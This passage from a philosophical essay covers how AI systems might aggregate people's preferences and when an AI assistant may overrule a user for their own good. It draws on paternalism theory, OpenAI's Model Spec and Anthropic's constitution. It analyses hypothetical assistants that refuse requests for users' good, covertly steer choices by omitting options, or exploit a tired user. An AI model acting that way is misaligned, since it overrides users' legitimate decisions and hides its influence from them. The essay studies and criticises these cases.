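The theorem doesn't fix the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, because someone who didn't know which resident they would be should assume an equal chance of being each one.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the first condition, for people and for AI. They also doubt that anyone could safely run such a system for all of humanity. It would have to infer billions of people's preferences, developers have little incentive to make it impartial, and whoever chose the weights would have enormous power. They propose instead that people negotiate norms for each kind of AI. For example, most users might say they would enjoy an AI that reproduces copyrighted stories. Summing preferences would then favour that AI, but negotiated rules could give the copyright holders a veto.

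People may fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that each group can run its own system where an AI hardly affects outsiders. Elsewhere, they suggest, an AI could follow the rules people would have agreed to if they had bargained. They also hope that rivals will at least accept minimal safety standards. The appeal to imagined bargains makes their view less distinctive than it first appears, because what people would agree to under better conditions is close to a laundered preference, though one about rules rather than outcomes.

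Rules for an AI may not help much if the company that runs it has other goals. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) describe how a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes engagement for the recommender, daily active users for the company and quarterly revenue for its investors. Each step loses information about what the user cared about, so Edelman and colleagues want to align AI systems and institutions together. One of their ideas is an intermediary that bargains for thousands of users and pays an AI company according to how much the users benefit by their own standards.

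They want both to use "thick models of value", which record why people care about something and how their values fit together. A list of preferences leaves this out. They think laundering the preferences doesn't fix this, because someone must still decide what counts as full information, and the preferences can't settle that. They also find plain written rules too thin. An AI told to be helpful might give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the concepts, and the word "helpful" doesn't determine which it should do.

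Their main example is a method that Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues developed. An AI interviews people about a hard case, such as how a chatbot should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply. Some who began with "Don't do it" later talked about putting her in touch with mentors she trusted. Participants then judged whether a person grows wiser by moving from one value to another, and these judgments determined which values came first. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

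That is encouraging, but Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are mostly theoretical and have few implementations. They may also underrate plain text. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a model trained on written rules gathered from a representative sample of US adults. The model showed less bias than one trained on the developer's own rules and did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) says that the constitutions leading companies now write for their models are very effective, and proposes a People's AI Constitution Council to give the public a say in them.

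### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long asked whether a representative should do what people want or what is good for them. Delegates follow voters' expressed preferences, while trustees follow their own judgment. In his 1774 *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, Burke, the city's new member of parliament, promised to put the voters' interests before his own and to give their wishes great weight, but he did not promise to obey their instructions. He thought a representative who gave up his own judgment to please the voters would be betraying them, and that it was absurd for people three hundred miles away to decide a question before anyone had debated it. He also believed that he served the whole nation, not just Bristol.

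Burke later voted against his constituents' wishes. By 1780 he had annoyed them so much that he couldn't win, so he withdrew from the poll and accepted a safe seat from a patron. Voters could therefore stop a trustee they disliked from representing them, but they couldn't keep him out of parliament.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes Andrew Rehfeld's argument that the old debate treats three separate questions as one: whose good a representative aims at, whose judgment they rely on, and how far they respond to the threat of removal. These questions can be answered separately, so the town's AI could aim at the good of all the residents, take Ana's word for what is good for Ana, and still be easy to switch off.

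Hanna Pitkin, whose *The Concept of Representation* (1967) shaped the modern debate, thought each side was partly right. A representative must act in people's interest, treat them as capable of judging for themselves, and act in such a way that they don't object to what is done in their name. A representative who goes against their wishes owes them an explanation. So if the town's AI chose the Quiet feed, it would have to tell the residents why, and if they kept objecting, it would be failing as their representative even if they slept better. This seems a sensible rule for an AI, but it assumes that someone can tell what people's interests are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Pitkin never adequately specifies how to identify them.

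### Voting against one's own clicks

People can also vote for something different from what they choose in private. A driver who likes to park on the pavement might still vote to ban it. In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau contrasted the will of all, which is the sum of people's private wills, with the general will, which aims at the common interest. He argued that citizens voting on a law should ask whether it serves the common interest, not whether it suits them.

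Suppose that at noon the town votes to close the Engaging feed at eleven each night, and at half past eleven all three residents try to open it. An AI that learned only from clicks would treat the law as an obstacle to what the residents want, even though they wanted the law too. The residents have bound themselves, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

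Brian Barry's *Political Argument* (1965) distinguishes two kinds of principle that could justify such a law. Want-regarding principles take people's wants as given and consider only how far a policy satisfies them and how it distributes the satisfaction. Ideal-regarding principles also consider other things, such as whether the wants are worth having. The closing time can therefore be an act of self-control or of paternalism, depending on the reason for it. If the law's supporters argue that residents want help in stopping, their reason is want-regarding. If they argue that late scrolling is a poor way to live, whatever anyone wants, their reason is ideal-regarding.

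People might vote to restrict a product they use because they know they will lack self-control at midnight. Or they may use it only because everyone else does. But a vote isn't always a better guide than a click, because one vote rarely decides anything. Ben can vote for early nights to feel virtuous without expecting to give anything up.

A majority may also bind people who don't want to be bound. If Chloe works late shifts and votes against the law, Ana and Ben have bound her along with themselves. Jon Elster compared constitutions to Ulysses' ropes in 1979, but conceded in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that constitutions often serve to bind other people. If Ana's only problem is self-control, a lock that each resident can set for themselves would help her without binding Chloe.

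### Laws on feeds, accounts and companions

Most of the recent laws restrict what companies may offer to minors. California's SB 976 prohibits companies from using algorithms to recommend posts to minors without a parent's consent. Google, Meta and TikTok asked a federal judge to block the law, and the judge refused in August 2026, according to MediaPost's *California Can Enforce Social Media Recommendation Restrictions, Judge Says* (2026). As enacted, the law applies only to users whom a company actually knows to be minors until 1 January 2027. From that date, the company must reasonably determine that a user is an adult.

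*Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judge held a personalized feed to be a "mirror" of the user's own interests, not free speech. "Interests" here means what users like to look at, not what is good for them. The comparison counted against the companies in court, though they might well use it to defend their feeds, since a mirror adds nothing to what people want. *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026) presents the objection of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the law violates teenagers' own right to receive what other users post.

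Other states restrict children's social media accounts. Ohio requires a parent's consent for children under 16. Florida bars children under 14 from the platforms its law covers and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15. A federal appeals court ruled for Ohio in June 2026. Mike Masnick, who writes for the site Techdirt, attributed the decision to moral panic. In October another appeals court found Florida's restrictions likely constitutional, according to MediaPost's *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules* (2026). Australia went further with a minimum age of 16 that parents can't waive, which took effect in December 2025.

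California and New York have laws specifically for companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner. California's SB 243, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. New York has required similar reminders for users of all ages since November 2025. These laws set a few duties for a new role, much as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend, and don't require companies to maximize anything.

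But the laws on feeds and accounts are poor examples of self-binding. Adults elected the legislators, while the restrictions fall on teenagers, who can't vote. The laws may still be justified, since most people accept more paternalism towards children, but they don't show that a society has voted to restrict its own conduct. The European Union's Digital Services Act does cover adults. It requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling the user, which gives users another option without restricting what they can choose.

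### Asking the public how a model should behave

Companies can also consult people directly. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree, and explained the rankings. A model then ranked the same replies according to OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's written rules for its models. The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

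OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Its reviewers considered risks that participants hadn't been asked to weigh, such as mass manipulation. The company acted as a trustee in Burke's sense, but the public had not elected it. It also chose the requests, admitted only people who could read English, and didn't check the final proposals with the participants. The 80 per cent figure depends partly on how the ranking model interpreted the rules, and participants never had to read the rules. The exercise therefore shows broad agreement with a model's interpretation of the rules in selected cases, but doesn't show consent to the rules themselves.

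*CoVal*, a follow-up by Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), examined the reasons behind the rankings by collecting around 15,000 criteria for good and bad replies to 986 requests. One request came from a manager who thought women too emotional to lead and wanted to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Participants favoured a clear moral objection but also a neutral tone that didn't scold. The researchers produced a short list of up to four compatible criteria for each request, and the list for this one included neither. They warn that the short lists often reflect the dominant views among participants.

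A rule can suit the public as a whole but suit many of its members badly. In a later test, scores based on the criteria matched the crowd's average ranking in about three quarters of comparisons, but an individual's choice in only a little over 60 per cent.

### Unjust norms, mistaken majorities and new roles

Norms can be unjust even when people accept them. An AI foreman that followed the norms of Jayamma's kiln would have promoted the men and kept her carrying bricks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognize that many norms are oppressive and would use only those that one could justify to everyone affected. But Jayamma might have accepted the justification. To say that she could reasonably have rejected it, one has to point to how the work harmed her, which is a claim about her interests.

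A vote doesn't remove the difficulty, because majorities can be wrong about what is good for them. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785 how much depends on the individual voter. Suppose each of the three residents has a probability *p* of correctly judging which feed is better for the town, and they judge independently. The majority is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

If *p* is 0.6, this comes to about 0.65 with three voters and about 0.98 with 101. If *p* is 0.4, it falls to about 0.35 with three voters and 0.02 with 101. Voting magnifies whatever tendency people already have, towards the truth or away from it. People who get their opinions from the same feed also don't judge independently, so a large majority may be little better evidence than a few votes. This is a good reason to make such laws easy to repeal and to check their effects, but hardly a reason to let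 a company decide instead.

Roles also give too little guidance in new cases. A librarian can draw on generations of practice, but nobody has long experience of being a good artificial companion. Suppose a widower asks one to speak as his late wife every evening. A friend might go along with it once and then worry about him. A therapist would have training and a professional body to answer to. An actor would play the part. The companion resembles all of them a little, and reminding him every three hours that it isn't human doesn't settle which role it should follow.

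Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have the AI work out which rule the people concerned would agree to. This requires estimating what the widower would gain or lose under each rule. The AI will probably speak as his wife for as long as he asks if gaining means getting what he wants, but it may have to stop if gaining means being better off.

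## When may a want be overruled for the person's own good?

If the companion stops speaking as the widower's wife because it judges he would be better off, it is being paternalistic. Paternalism means interfering with people or steering them, against or without their will, for their own good. Most people accept some paternalism but not all of it, so philosophers have looked for tests to separate the acceptable cases from the rest.

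### Consent, voluntariness and ends

Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin, who wrote about external preferences) calls an act or omission paternalistic if it meets three conditions. It must interfere with another person's liberty or autonomy, that person must not have consented, and the only reason for it must be a belief that it will promote that person's welfare, interests or values.

When the town's AI closes the Engaging feed at eleven because Ana asked it to, she has consented, so the AI isn't being paternalistic. If it closes the feed to save electricity, it isn't acting for her good. Showing Ana an accurate chart of her sleep is for her good, and she may not have asked for it, but it hardly interferes with her liberty.

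Refusals are harder to classify. A companion that refuses the widower stops doing something for him but doesn't prevent him from doing anything. Dworkin's definition covers omissions, but an omission seems to interfere with someone only if they had a claim to the help or few other places to get it. A friend who won't lend the widower money for drink leaves him free to ask somebody else. If he could use only one company's companion, a refusal from it would be close to a ban.

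Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986) makes the answer depend on whether the person's choice is voluntary. A soft paternalist interferes with a harmful choice only when it isn't voluntary enough, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. In Mill's example, a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him. A passer-by may seize him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If he knows the danger and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist lets him go, but a hard paternalist may hold him back. Feinberg rejected hard paternalism, and doubted that the soft kind should be called paternalism, since it protects people from choices that aren't really theirs.

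Economists and lawyers often use "soft" and "hard" to describe how strong the pressure is. *The Storrs Lectures* (Sunstein, 2013) classifies warnings and default settings as soft and bans as hard. Feinberg, by contrast, counts grabbing the man who doesn't know about the bridge as soft paternalism, although it uses force.

Sunstein also separates paternalism about means from paternalism about ends. A means paternalist accepts people's goals and suggests better ways to reach them, much as a GPS suggests a better route to the driver's chosen destination. An ends paternalist replaces people's goals, for example by steering them towards a long life when they would knowingly risk a shorter one for something they value more.

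Even true information can influence people's ends as well as their choice of means. The US government once proposed grading cars by letter for fuel economy. Drivers do want to save money, but grading fuel economy and not acceleration or style would influence what they care about. Ana's sleep chart has the same problem if the AI never shows her how much she enjoyed her evenings. Sunstein thinks a government that could see everything a person cares about, and inform them accurately about all of it, would not be paternalistic at all.

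### From defaults to bans

In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defended what they call libertarian paternalism. Many employees never join a pension scheme that would benefit them, only because joining takes effort. Their employer can enrol them automatically and let them leave. The policy is libertarian because nobody has to stay, and paternalistic because the employer chose the default to make employees better off, "as judged by themselves".

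This standard excludes paternalism about ends, but it doesn't settle which of a person's judgements counts. Ana judges her late night differently at midnight and at seven the next morning. Like Mary with her health plan, she might also come to prefer whichever option was the default. The standard works best where people's judgements hardly vary, as with bank charges that nobody wants to pay.

In such cases, information may be enough. Sunstein cites a field experiment in which text reminders that a payment was due improved borrowers' repayment as much as cutting their interest payments by 25 per cent. He also cites a study in which people who had answered a survey that merely drew their attention to overdraft fees were less likely to incur one the following month.

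Sarah Conly argues in *Against Autonomy* (2013) that gentle measures often fail the people who most need them, and that governments should then use coercion. She would ban cigarettes, and she supported New York's attempt to stop the sale of sugary drinks in containers of more than sixteen ounces. But she too is mainly a paternalist about means. In her view, a ban is justified only if it stops people from acting against their own long-term goals, it works, it does more good than harm, and no less burdensome measure would work as well.

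An invented example shows what Conly and Sunstein disagree about. Suppose 100 people use the Engaging feed late at night. Closing it at eleven would make 70 of them better off by 3 units of welfare each and the other 30 worse off by 2. A lock that nobody can open then gains

70 × 3 − 30 × 2 = 150.

With a default, the feed closes at eleven, but anyone can reopen it at a cost of 0.1 in time and annoyance. Suppose the 30 all reopen it, and so do 28 of the 70 who would have been better off in bed. The default gains

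42 × 3 − 58 × 0.1 = 120.2,

so the lock is better. But if closing the feed helps only 50 people and hurts the other 50, and two fifths of those it helps still reopen it, the lock gains 50 and the default gains 83. Conly's argument is therefore strongest for products such as cigarettes, which harm nearly everyone who uses them, and weaker for a feed that suits some people quite well.

Sunstein accepts that a ban is sometimes best, though he expects nudges to be the right answer more often. He relies on the idea of an internality, a harm that people's choices do to their own future selves, and illustrates it with brain research by Jason Mitchell and colleagues. When impatient people predicted their own future enjoyment, one brain region responded almost as it did when they predicted a stranger's present enjoyment. But people trade off their present and future interests all the time without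 anybody's permission, as when Ana works tonight for money she will receive tomorrow. The finding therefore doesn't by itself justify protecting Ana's future self from her present self, as even Mill would protect one person from another.

### Whether paternalism is an insult

None of these sums counts being overruled as a loss. The philosophers Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong think this leaves out the main objection to paternalism. Shiffrin argued in a 2000 article that paternalists substitute their own judgement for another person's, on a matter that is properly that person's to control, because they think theirs is better. This can happen without any loss of liberty. Suppose Ben asks the AI to draft a letter, and it refuses because it thinks he relies on it too much. He can still write the letter or ask someone else, but the AI has treated a decision about his own habits as one for it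 to make.

Quong's *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011) defines paternalism by its motive, a negative judgement about someone's ability to make a good decision for themselves even with the relevant information. He considers it wrong unless weightier reasons justify it, because it denies people the status of free and equal citizens who can plan their own lives. On this view, overruling Ana is as insulting when an AI predicts her moods perfectly as when it guesses, whereas on the welfare view the AI's accuracy would be a reason to let it intervene more.

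A poor opinion of someone's judgement isn't always insulting. Clients pay accountants to tell them when their arithmetic is wrong. The insult seems to come from acting on the opinion without asking. This is a strong reason for an AI to offer Ana a lock before setting one, even when it is nearly certain the lock would help her.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron made a related complaint about nudges when he reviewed Sunstein's *Why Nudge?* (2014) in The New York Review of Books. The theory divides people into ordinary choosers, with their laziness and rules of thumb, and a "we" who understand these weaknesses and arrange other people's options. Automatic enrolment in a retirement plan uses people's inertia to get the result that thinking would have produced, without teaching them to think about retirement. A nudger acts for the chooser's ends but treats their choosing as a mere means to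 those ends. Waldron accuses Sunstein of dismissing this worry by treating autonomy as a stand-in for welfare.

Waldron also shows how a true statement can manipulate people. Americans report about 112 million episodes of drunk driving a year, and 10,228 people died in alcohol-related crashes in 2010, so roughly one episode in 11,000 ends in a death. A campaigner who wants fewer drunk drivers will instead mention that alcohol plays a part in 31 per cent of traffic deaths. Both figures are correct, but the second is almost no help in judging how dangerous a given drive is. Waldron thinks the example shows something slightly demeaning about nudges in general, though he doesn't accuse Sunstein of choosing statistics this way.

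He admits that a single nudge, such as automatic enrolment, seems harmless and even sensible, but he dislikes "nudge-world", where someone has arranged almost every choice a person makes. He calls himself a poor chooser and would rather become a better one.

### Choice engines

Sunstein has since proposed that AI "choice engines" do much of this work. In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, Sunstein (2024) expected them to save people time and money and improve their health and safety. In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2025) argued more fully that people lack information and have biases, so they make choices that harm their future selves. These harms are called internalities. A choice engine, which the law might authorize or even require, would correct for both the missing information and the biases, and would tailor its help to what each person cares about.

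Suppose Ana is buying a car. A fuel-economy label is based on an average driver. A choice engine could use the distance she drives, the price she pays for fuel and her dislike of small cars. It could put the two or three best models first and still let her buy any car on the market. Sunstein imagines a government that informs people about everything they care about, and a choice engine would come closer to that than any label.

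Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, claims that choice engines can respect people's autonomy and also their dignity, which Waldron thought he had neglected. In both papers he warns that companies or officials might use the engines to exploit people's biases and that the engines might deceive, so he wants legal safeguards. In the 2025 paper he adds that an engine might have its own biases, including some that no human has and nobody can anticipate.

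Cosmos Institute replies that the engine is most dangerous when it works. If judgement needs practice, as Mill thought, then after ten years of good recommendations Ana may still be free to refuse them but no longer able to judge when she should. The engine also classifies her habits as biases or real preferences. As her choices come to follow its suggestions, its model of what she "really" wants comes to reflect its own influence on her.

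Two other points in the essay seem important. Years of deferring to a good engine make a person an easy target if its owner starts to exploit her. And people already in the habit of thinking decisions through will probably use the engine for information, while others let it decide for them, which would widen an inequality that is hard to measure.

The argument applies to some choices more than others. Drivers who follow a GPS may lose their sense of direction, but they still decide where to go. Letting an engine find the cheapest electricity tariff is similar, since people don't discover what they value by comparing tariffs. But people often do learn what matters to them by weighing careers or medical treatments. In those cases choosing the means also shapes the ends, so Sunstein's assurance that the engine only helps with means no longer holds. An engine could reduce the danger by laying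 out the trade-offs and asking Ana what she thinks of them before it ranks the options.

### When the paternalist is one company's assistant

Writers on paternalism mostly had governments in mind. A company's assistant can't fine or imprison anyone, so it has less power than a government over any one decision, but a single developer's settings can affect far more decisions. If 100 million people each make one request a day and the assistant wrongly overrules one request in a thousand, it wrongs 100,000 people daily, all in the same way. If the same assistant helps people with meals, medicines and messages to friends, one company could also design the nudges in many parts of their lives.

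The company also has its own interests. Sunstein noted in 2013 that firms that don't exploit their customers' mistakes sometimes lose out to rivals that do. Waldron concluded that gentle paternalism toward customers therefore requires firm rules for sellers. If the small diet drink is to be the default, someone has to stop retailers from changing the default for their own benefit. When an assistant recommends an upgrade "for your own good", the recommendation might really be meant to help Ana, but she can't easily tell it from a sales pitch presented as concern for her welfare.

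The assistant may know that Ana has the next day off, which answers the objection that paternalists treat different people alike. But it may also notice when she is tired and will agree to anything, and could take advantage of that. However, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or intent, since it can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction. That usually makes it a worse judge of Ana's good than a friend would be.

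Ana can also leave her assistant, which she can't do with a state. If she has several good assistants to choose from, one that refuses her request hardly restricts her. Leaving gets harder once an assistant holds years of her notes and knows how she likes things done, or if the town has installed only one. Competition may also reward assistants that never object to anything. And she has no reason to leave if she doesn't notice that the assistant is steering her.

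### What developers tell their assistants to do

An assistant that thinks a request is bad for a user can respond in at least four ways. It can inform the user of the relevant facts, advise against the plan, or openly decline to help. It can steer the user covertly, for instance by leaving late flights out of a list because it thinks the user should stay at home. Covert steering is the hardest to defend, because a user who doesn't know about it can't argue with it or go elsewhere. Informing and advising leave the decision with the user, though Waldron's statistics show that selective informing can turn into steering.

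OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) compares the assistant to a conscientious employee. The assistant may "politely push back" when a request runs counter to the user's best interests, but should respect the user's final decision. Pushing back in this way is advice, which isn't paternalism under Dworkin's conditions. The *Model Spec* also forbids the assistant to go beyond the tasks a user has agreed to, even if this seems best for the user. If Ana asks it to plan a late evening, it may mention her early start but may not cancel her cinema ticket.

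Under OpenAI's rules, the assistant should answer medical, legal and financial questions with information, but not with definitive advice that a licensed professional would be better placed to give. If someone asks whether to buy shares in a company called Acme, OpenAI's example answer declines to give direct advice but adds that broad index funds serve most people's goals better, which is fairly close to advice. Whether the rule is paternalistic depends on its motive. It may protect users from bad advice, but OpenAI also lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its goals, and a refusal for that reason isn't for the user's good.

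The document goes further when it is doubtful that a choice is voluntary. In one example, a user who hasn't slept for two nights feels close to universal truths and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. The approved reply suggests rest and a conversation with a professional or someone the user trusts, and doesn't search for flights. This is a good example of soft paternalism in Feinberg's sense, since the user may well feel differently after some sleep and can still fly later. The rejected reply encourages the user and lists flights. OpenAI doesn't include a reply that voices concern but still lists flights, which would have shown more clearly whether the assistant should advise or decline.

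OpenAI has a rule, dated to October 2025 in its *Model Release Notes*, that forbids relationships that undermine a user's capacity or desire for meaningful human relationships. Neither users nor developers can switch it off. Suppose the widower understands exactly what the evenings are doing to him and prefers his wife's voice to new friends. Refusing him for his own good would be hard paternalism about ends, because it rejects what he wants from life. A better defence of the rule is that a company that builds the companion would be helping to wear away his ability to live with other people, and it may refuse on its own account, much as a bartender may stop serving a regular customer.

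The same notes describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026, mainly about teenagers, false premises and clarity about the assistant's limits. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the assistant should refuse to help conceal harm and encourage teenagers to involve parents or other trusted adults. Feinberg's test supports more protection for teenagers because a fourteen-year-old's choices are less fully voluntary than an adult's, though many seventeen-year-olds will find the rules insulting.

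*Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reported in January that Anthropic was moving away from training its Claude models to follow a simple list. Anthropic's announcement says the new document, called a constitution, explains the reasons behind the company's intentions because this seems more likely to cultivate good values in training. Under the constitution, Claude should care about users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic or dishonest. If a user wants help with something legal that endangers only the user, Claude should weigh the person's welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy.

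OpenAI is more wary than Anthropic of letting a model act on its own view of the good. It describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. It reasons that if a company trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality for everyone. OpenAI prefers a few fixed rules and many defaults that users can change. Anthropic's approach should handle unforeseen cases better, while OpenAI's makes it easier for users to know in advance when the assistant will refuse. For most requests, both lead the assistant to give a warning and then help.

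The table applies the tests to the main rules. "Soft" and "hard" have Feinberg's meaning.

| Rule | What the assistant does | Kind of paternalism | Means or ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: push back, then respect the decision | Advises | None | Means |
| OpenAI: no definitive medical, legal or financial advice | Informs, declines to decide | Soft at most, depending on the motive | Means |
| OpenAI: no flight search for a user with signs of mania | Declines | Soft | Means |
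| OpenAI: no relationship that undermines human ties | Declines | Hard, if the user understands and accepts the cost | Ends |
| OpenAI: extra protection for ages 13 to 17 | Advises, declines | Mostly soft | Both |
| Anthropic: favour autonomy when only the user is at risk | Advises, usually helps | Usually none | Means |
| Anthropic: suggest professional help, which users can turn off unless there are signs of risk | Advises | None, or soft if there are signs of risk | Means |

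OpenAI and Anthropic both reject covert steering, but their rules differ. OpenAI forbids the assistant to follow a developer's instructions silently if that would mislead the user, unless the developer has marked the instructions as confidential. With that exception, a diet app could apparently have the assistant favour low-calorie recipes without revealing why. OpenAI is stricter about its own interests. The assistant may not pursue revenue for the company, and OpenAI's sample reply to a user who is short of money and asks about upgrading explains that the free plan may be enough. Under a general test in Anthropic's constitution, something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. This rule is better because it also covers steering that the assistant thinks is good for the user.

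Written rules are evidence only of how the companies intend their models to behave. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and Anthropic concedes that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

The constitution's most useful idea for the widower's case is that people may rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. The companion could ask him one afternoon, when he isn't missing her voice, whether he wants the evenings to continue. If he says yes, the case for overruling him is weak. But he may say yes because he believes the evenings are helping him grieve, while the companion expects them to leave him lonelier in a year. They would then share a goal but disagree about how likely the evenings are to achieve it.

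## Whose beliefs supply the probabilities?

Suppose the widower and his companion agree that the evenings are worth 10 if they help him grieve and −10 if they leave him lonelier. He thinks the evenings have a 70 per cent chance of helping, so for him their expected utility is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. The companion puts the chance at 30 per cent and gets −4. Both calculations are correct, so the evenings have no single expected utility until someone decides whose probabilities to use.

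A society has the same problem. Even if its members agreed on what utility measures and how to compare it between people, an AI would have no total to maximize if they disagreed about the probabilities. Many political disputes seem to be of this kind. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) write in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* that everyone wants peace and prosperity, but people have very different views about how to get them.

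### Why Harsanyi's theorem needs shared beliefs

Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum of people's utilities relies on the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and the Pareto principle. Under the Pareto principle, society is indifferent between two gambles if everyone is, and prefers one gamble if someone prefers it and nobody prefers the other.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) uses an example about fruit to explain why these assumptions lead to adding utilities. Suppose Ana and Ben both like coconuts least, Ana quite likes apples, and Ben quite likes strawberries. The outcome in which both get coconuts has a social utility of 0. Now compare two gambles on a fair coin.

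| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Apple for Ana, strawberry for Ben | Coconuts for both |
| Apart | Apple for Ana, coconut for Ben | Coconut for Ana, strawberry for Ben |

Together and Apart each give Ana an even chance of an apple and Ben an even chance of a strawberry. Both people are indifferent between the two gambles, so society must be too. The expected utility of Together is half the value of pleasing both, and that of Apart is half the value of pleasing only Ana plus half the value of pleasing only Ben. The value of pleasing both therefore equals the sum of the values of pleasing each alone. When only Ana's fruit varies, society has to rank gambles as she does, so the value of pleasing her is her utility multiplied by a fixed weight. The same is true of Ben, so society's utility is a weighted sum of theirs.

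The proof fails if Ana and Ben disagree about the coin's odds. If Ben thinks heads is more likely, he prefers Together, because it gives him his strawberry when the coin lands heads. Since he is no longer indifferent, we can't conclude anything about society's preference.

Even with shared probabilities, it is unclear what the theorem adds up. Suppose Ana prefers an even chance of $1,000 to a certain $500. Her utilities must then satisfy

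*U*(1000) − *U*(500) > *U*(500) − *U*(0).

This only restates her taste for the gamble, although it looks as if the second $500 would please her more than the first. Amartya Sen objected on these grounds that Harsanyi had not shown that the numbers measure welfare. In *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (2018), Mongin and Pivato reply that further assumptions could give the numbers that meaning, so the objection shows only that Harsanyi's argument is incomplete.

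### The impossibility of combining different beliefs

Economists call a situation risk when the probabilities are given, as in roulette, and uncertainty when they aren't, as in a horse race. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that a person whose choices under uncertainty meet certain conditions acts as if maximizing expected utility using their own probabilities. Since these probabilities can differ between people, one might try to extend Harsanyi's theorem to Savage's setting by combining people's beliefs as well as their utilities.

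In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered groups that form their beliefs only from their members' beliefs and their values only from their members' values. They required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share, and never to choose an option when every member thinks another is better. They proved that, in general, such a group must take its beliefs from a single member.

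Philippe Mongin proved a related result in 1995 using Savage's conditions. Suppose that two people and their society all satisfy these conditions, that society respects the Pareto principle, and that the two people rank at least one pair of options the same way. Then if their utilities differ, their probabilities must be identical. Real people differ in both, so no society that satisfies Savage's conditions and the Pareto principle can represent them.

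Suppose Ana thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.9 and Ben thinks it is 0.1. Society can respect every preference they share by adding up their expected utilities, each calculated with that person's own probabilities. With equal weights, this sum multiplies Ana's utility in the rain by 0.9 and Ben's by only 0.1. Ana's utility therefore counts nine times as much as Ben's if it rains, and one-ninth as much if it stays dry. But Savage's conditions require society to value outcomes in the same way whatever the weather. Society can meet those conditions and respect every shared preference only if Ana and Ben agree about the chance of rain.

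An AI that serves people with different beliefs must either sometimes go against what everyone prefers, let the weight it gives each person depend on events, or use only one person's beliefs. Few people would defend the last option, but the other two both have serious supporters.

### Agreement that rests on incompatible beliefs

Going against everyone's preferences sounds hard to justify. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler defend it with the example of two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel at dawn. Either can still back down. Each man gives a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which would kill him. Each also believes that he has an 85 per cent chance of winning. He therefore expects

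0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10,

which is slightly better than not fighting. Both men want the duel, so by the Pareto principle society should want it too.

But the two beliefs can't both be true, since the men's chances of winning would add up to 170 per cent. The table shows what each man should expect for any given odds.

| First man's chance of winning | First man expects | Second man expects | Total |
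|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.10 | −4.10 | −4 |
| 0.50 | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| 0.15 | −4.10 | 0.10 | −4 |

The total is −4 in every row because one man always wins and the other always dies. An observer who weighs the men equally can therefore see that the duel is a bad idea without knowing who is the better shot. Both men think it is a good idea only because they are using different rows.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls such agreement spurious unanimity. In his example, a poor country is deciding whether to accept a bridge to a richer, more Westernized neighbour. Some of its citizens want the old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to bring in enough people and products to destroy it. The rest love the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. They all want the bridge, and an international organization will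 build it as soon as they agree. Mongin argues that the organization shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to pay for the bridge. In his view, a preference gives an outside observer a reason to act only if there are reasons behind it, and here the citizens' reasons contradict each other.

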